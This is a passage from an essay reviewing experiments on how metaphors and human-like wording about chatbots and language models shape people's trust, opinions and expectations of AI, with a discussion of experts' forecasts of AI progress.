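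By contrast, people were more willing to cooperate with a bot when its metaphor was warm (the toddler or the professional), and they wrote more to it, an average of 101 words compared with 82. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found a benefit from expected warmth in 2023, when they told people that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but people who expected it to be caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Perhaps high expectations of competence backfire, and expectations of warmth don't, because a user can easily see whether a bot has found the right flight but has much less evidence of whether it cares about her.

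Neither experiment isolates the effect of an analogy. "Modelled on a toddler" is also a claim by the bot's makers about how good it is, and someone who believes them should lower their expectations. A plain warning that the bot often makes mistakes might have had the same effect, but Khadpe and colleagues did not test one.

### The same facts in different words

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. They made two versions of each article, which gave the same facts in different words. One version described the systems in human terms and the other did not. For example, the first said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second said that nobody understands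 "the mechanisms behind them".

Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. A separate group read articles about the dangers of AI, and one article compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 participants, 97 of them in the group that read about dangers.

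The researchers analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as they were if it made some. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small.

When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. But the articles about dangers clearly made people think worse of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. This shows that one reading session can change opinions, so the lack of an effect from wording was not simply due to people ignoring what they read.

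The articles about dangers also made people less confident in safety testing, with a factor of about 37. This result is less secure because everyone answered one set of questions on that topic before reading and a different set afterwards, so some of the change could have come from the questions. The comparison between the two wordings does not have this problem, since both groups answered the same questions.

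The articles about dangers gave readers a worse opinion of AI, but even these did not clearly change what readers expected AI to do. For the overall expectation that AI will replace human workers, the results favoured no change by a factor of 7. They were inconclusive on whether the articles changed the expectation that people could lose control of AI.

The questions closest to such a forecast asked whether AI will be at least as good as human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. For the articles on language models, the results were inconclusive for doctors and gave weak evidence for teachers that wording mattered. With 13 outcomes, one weak result could easily be due to chance. But the experiment provides less evidence about expectations of AI's ability than about general opinions of AI.

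Hou and colleagues report that Inie and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to probabilistic automation*, also found that human-like language made no overall difference to how much people trusted an AI system. One of the researchers on the 2024 study, Emily Bender, helped to coin "stochastic parrot" and has criticised terms such as "hallucination" for suggesting that a model perceives things. A finding that such language increases trust would have supported her criticism, which makes the lack of an overall effect more convincing.

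### Why a toddler matters more than a verb

These results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. The people in the study by Khadpe and colleagues were about to use an unfamiliar bot, and the metaphor was nearly all they knew about it. The people in the study by Hou and colleagues answered questions about AI in general, and most of them must already have had opinions about it. In the Pew survey, 96% of adults had heard at least a little about AI. Changing a few words probably has less effect on readers who already know something about the subject.

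One study also used much more explicit metaphors than the other. Hearing that a bot is modelled on a toddler tells people something specific about it, whereas they may not even notice the word "thinks" in a description of a model, because people have said for decades that a slow computer is thinking.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which people watched videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. As the title indicates, the companion videos affected which mental capacities people thought the models had. This is better evidence that an explicit comparison can change beliefs about language models in general, and it does not conflict with the finding that a few human-like verbs make little difference.

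The effects of long exposure are harder to study. Participants in Hou and colleagues' study spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, whereas people may hear that AI "learns" and "understands" every day for years. Hou and colleagues accept that small effects could build up, or could matter because so many people read about AI. The rise in human-like metaphors that Cheng and colleagues found would fit such a build-up, but it would also fit chatbots becoming better at conversation. Following the same people for several years would help to separate these explanations, especially if researchers recorded both what people read and which products they used.

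### Forecasts of what AI can do

Few studies, if any, seem to have directly tested whether comparisons to autocomplete, a parrot or a collage change what people expect a model to be able to do. Lin lists dismissing a system's competence as a consequence of seeing it as autocomplete. Mishra and Henriksen likewise think that comparing a model to a calculator or a blurry JPEG hides its capacity to produce surprising results. Both claims imply that people who hear these comparisons will expect too little of a model.

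Researchers could test this fairly easily by telling one group that a language model is like autocomplete, another that it is like a student, and a third nothing. Each group would predict whether a particular model will solve each of 50 new problems, and the researchers would run the model and count the correct predictions. If the autocomplete group predicted too many failures and the other groups did not, the analogy would be the cause. Asking about mental capacities, as in the experiment with videos, is not a substitute, because a person can believe that a model has no intentions and still expect it to prove a theorem.

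Forecasts show that AI experts can also expect too little of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts and from people with a good forecasting record. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The forecasts do not show that any analogy, including "autocomplete", caused the error. The experts may have extended an older and slower trend, or failed to foresee how much companies would spend. To link the error to an analogy, one would at least need to know which comparisons the experts had in mind, and whether those who thought of AI as autocomplete made worse forecasts than the rest.

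An analogy may not be the cause of a bad forecast in the same paper. Bender and Koller's mistaken prediction about arithmetic, for example, came from their argument about meaning, which the octopus analogy only illustrated.
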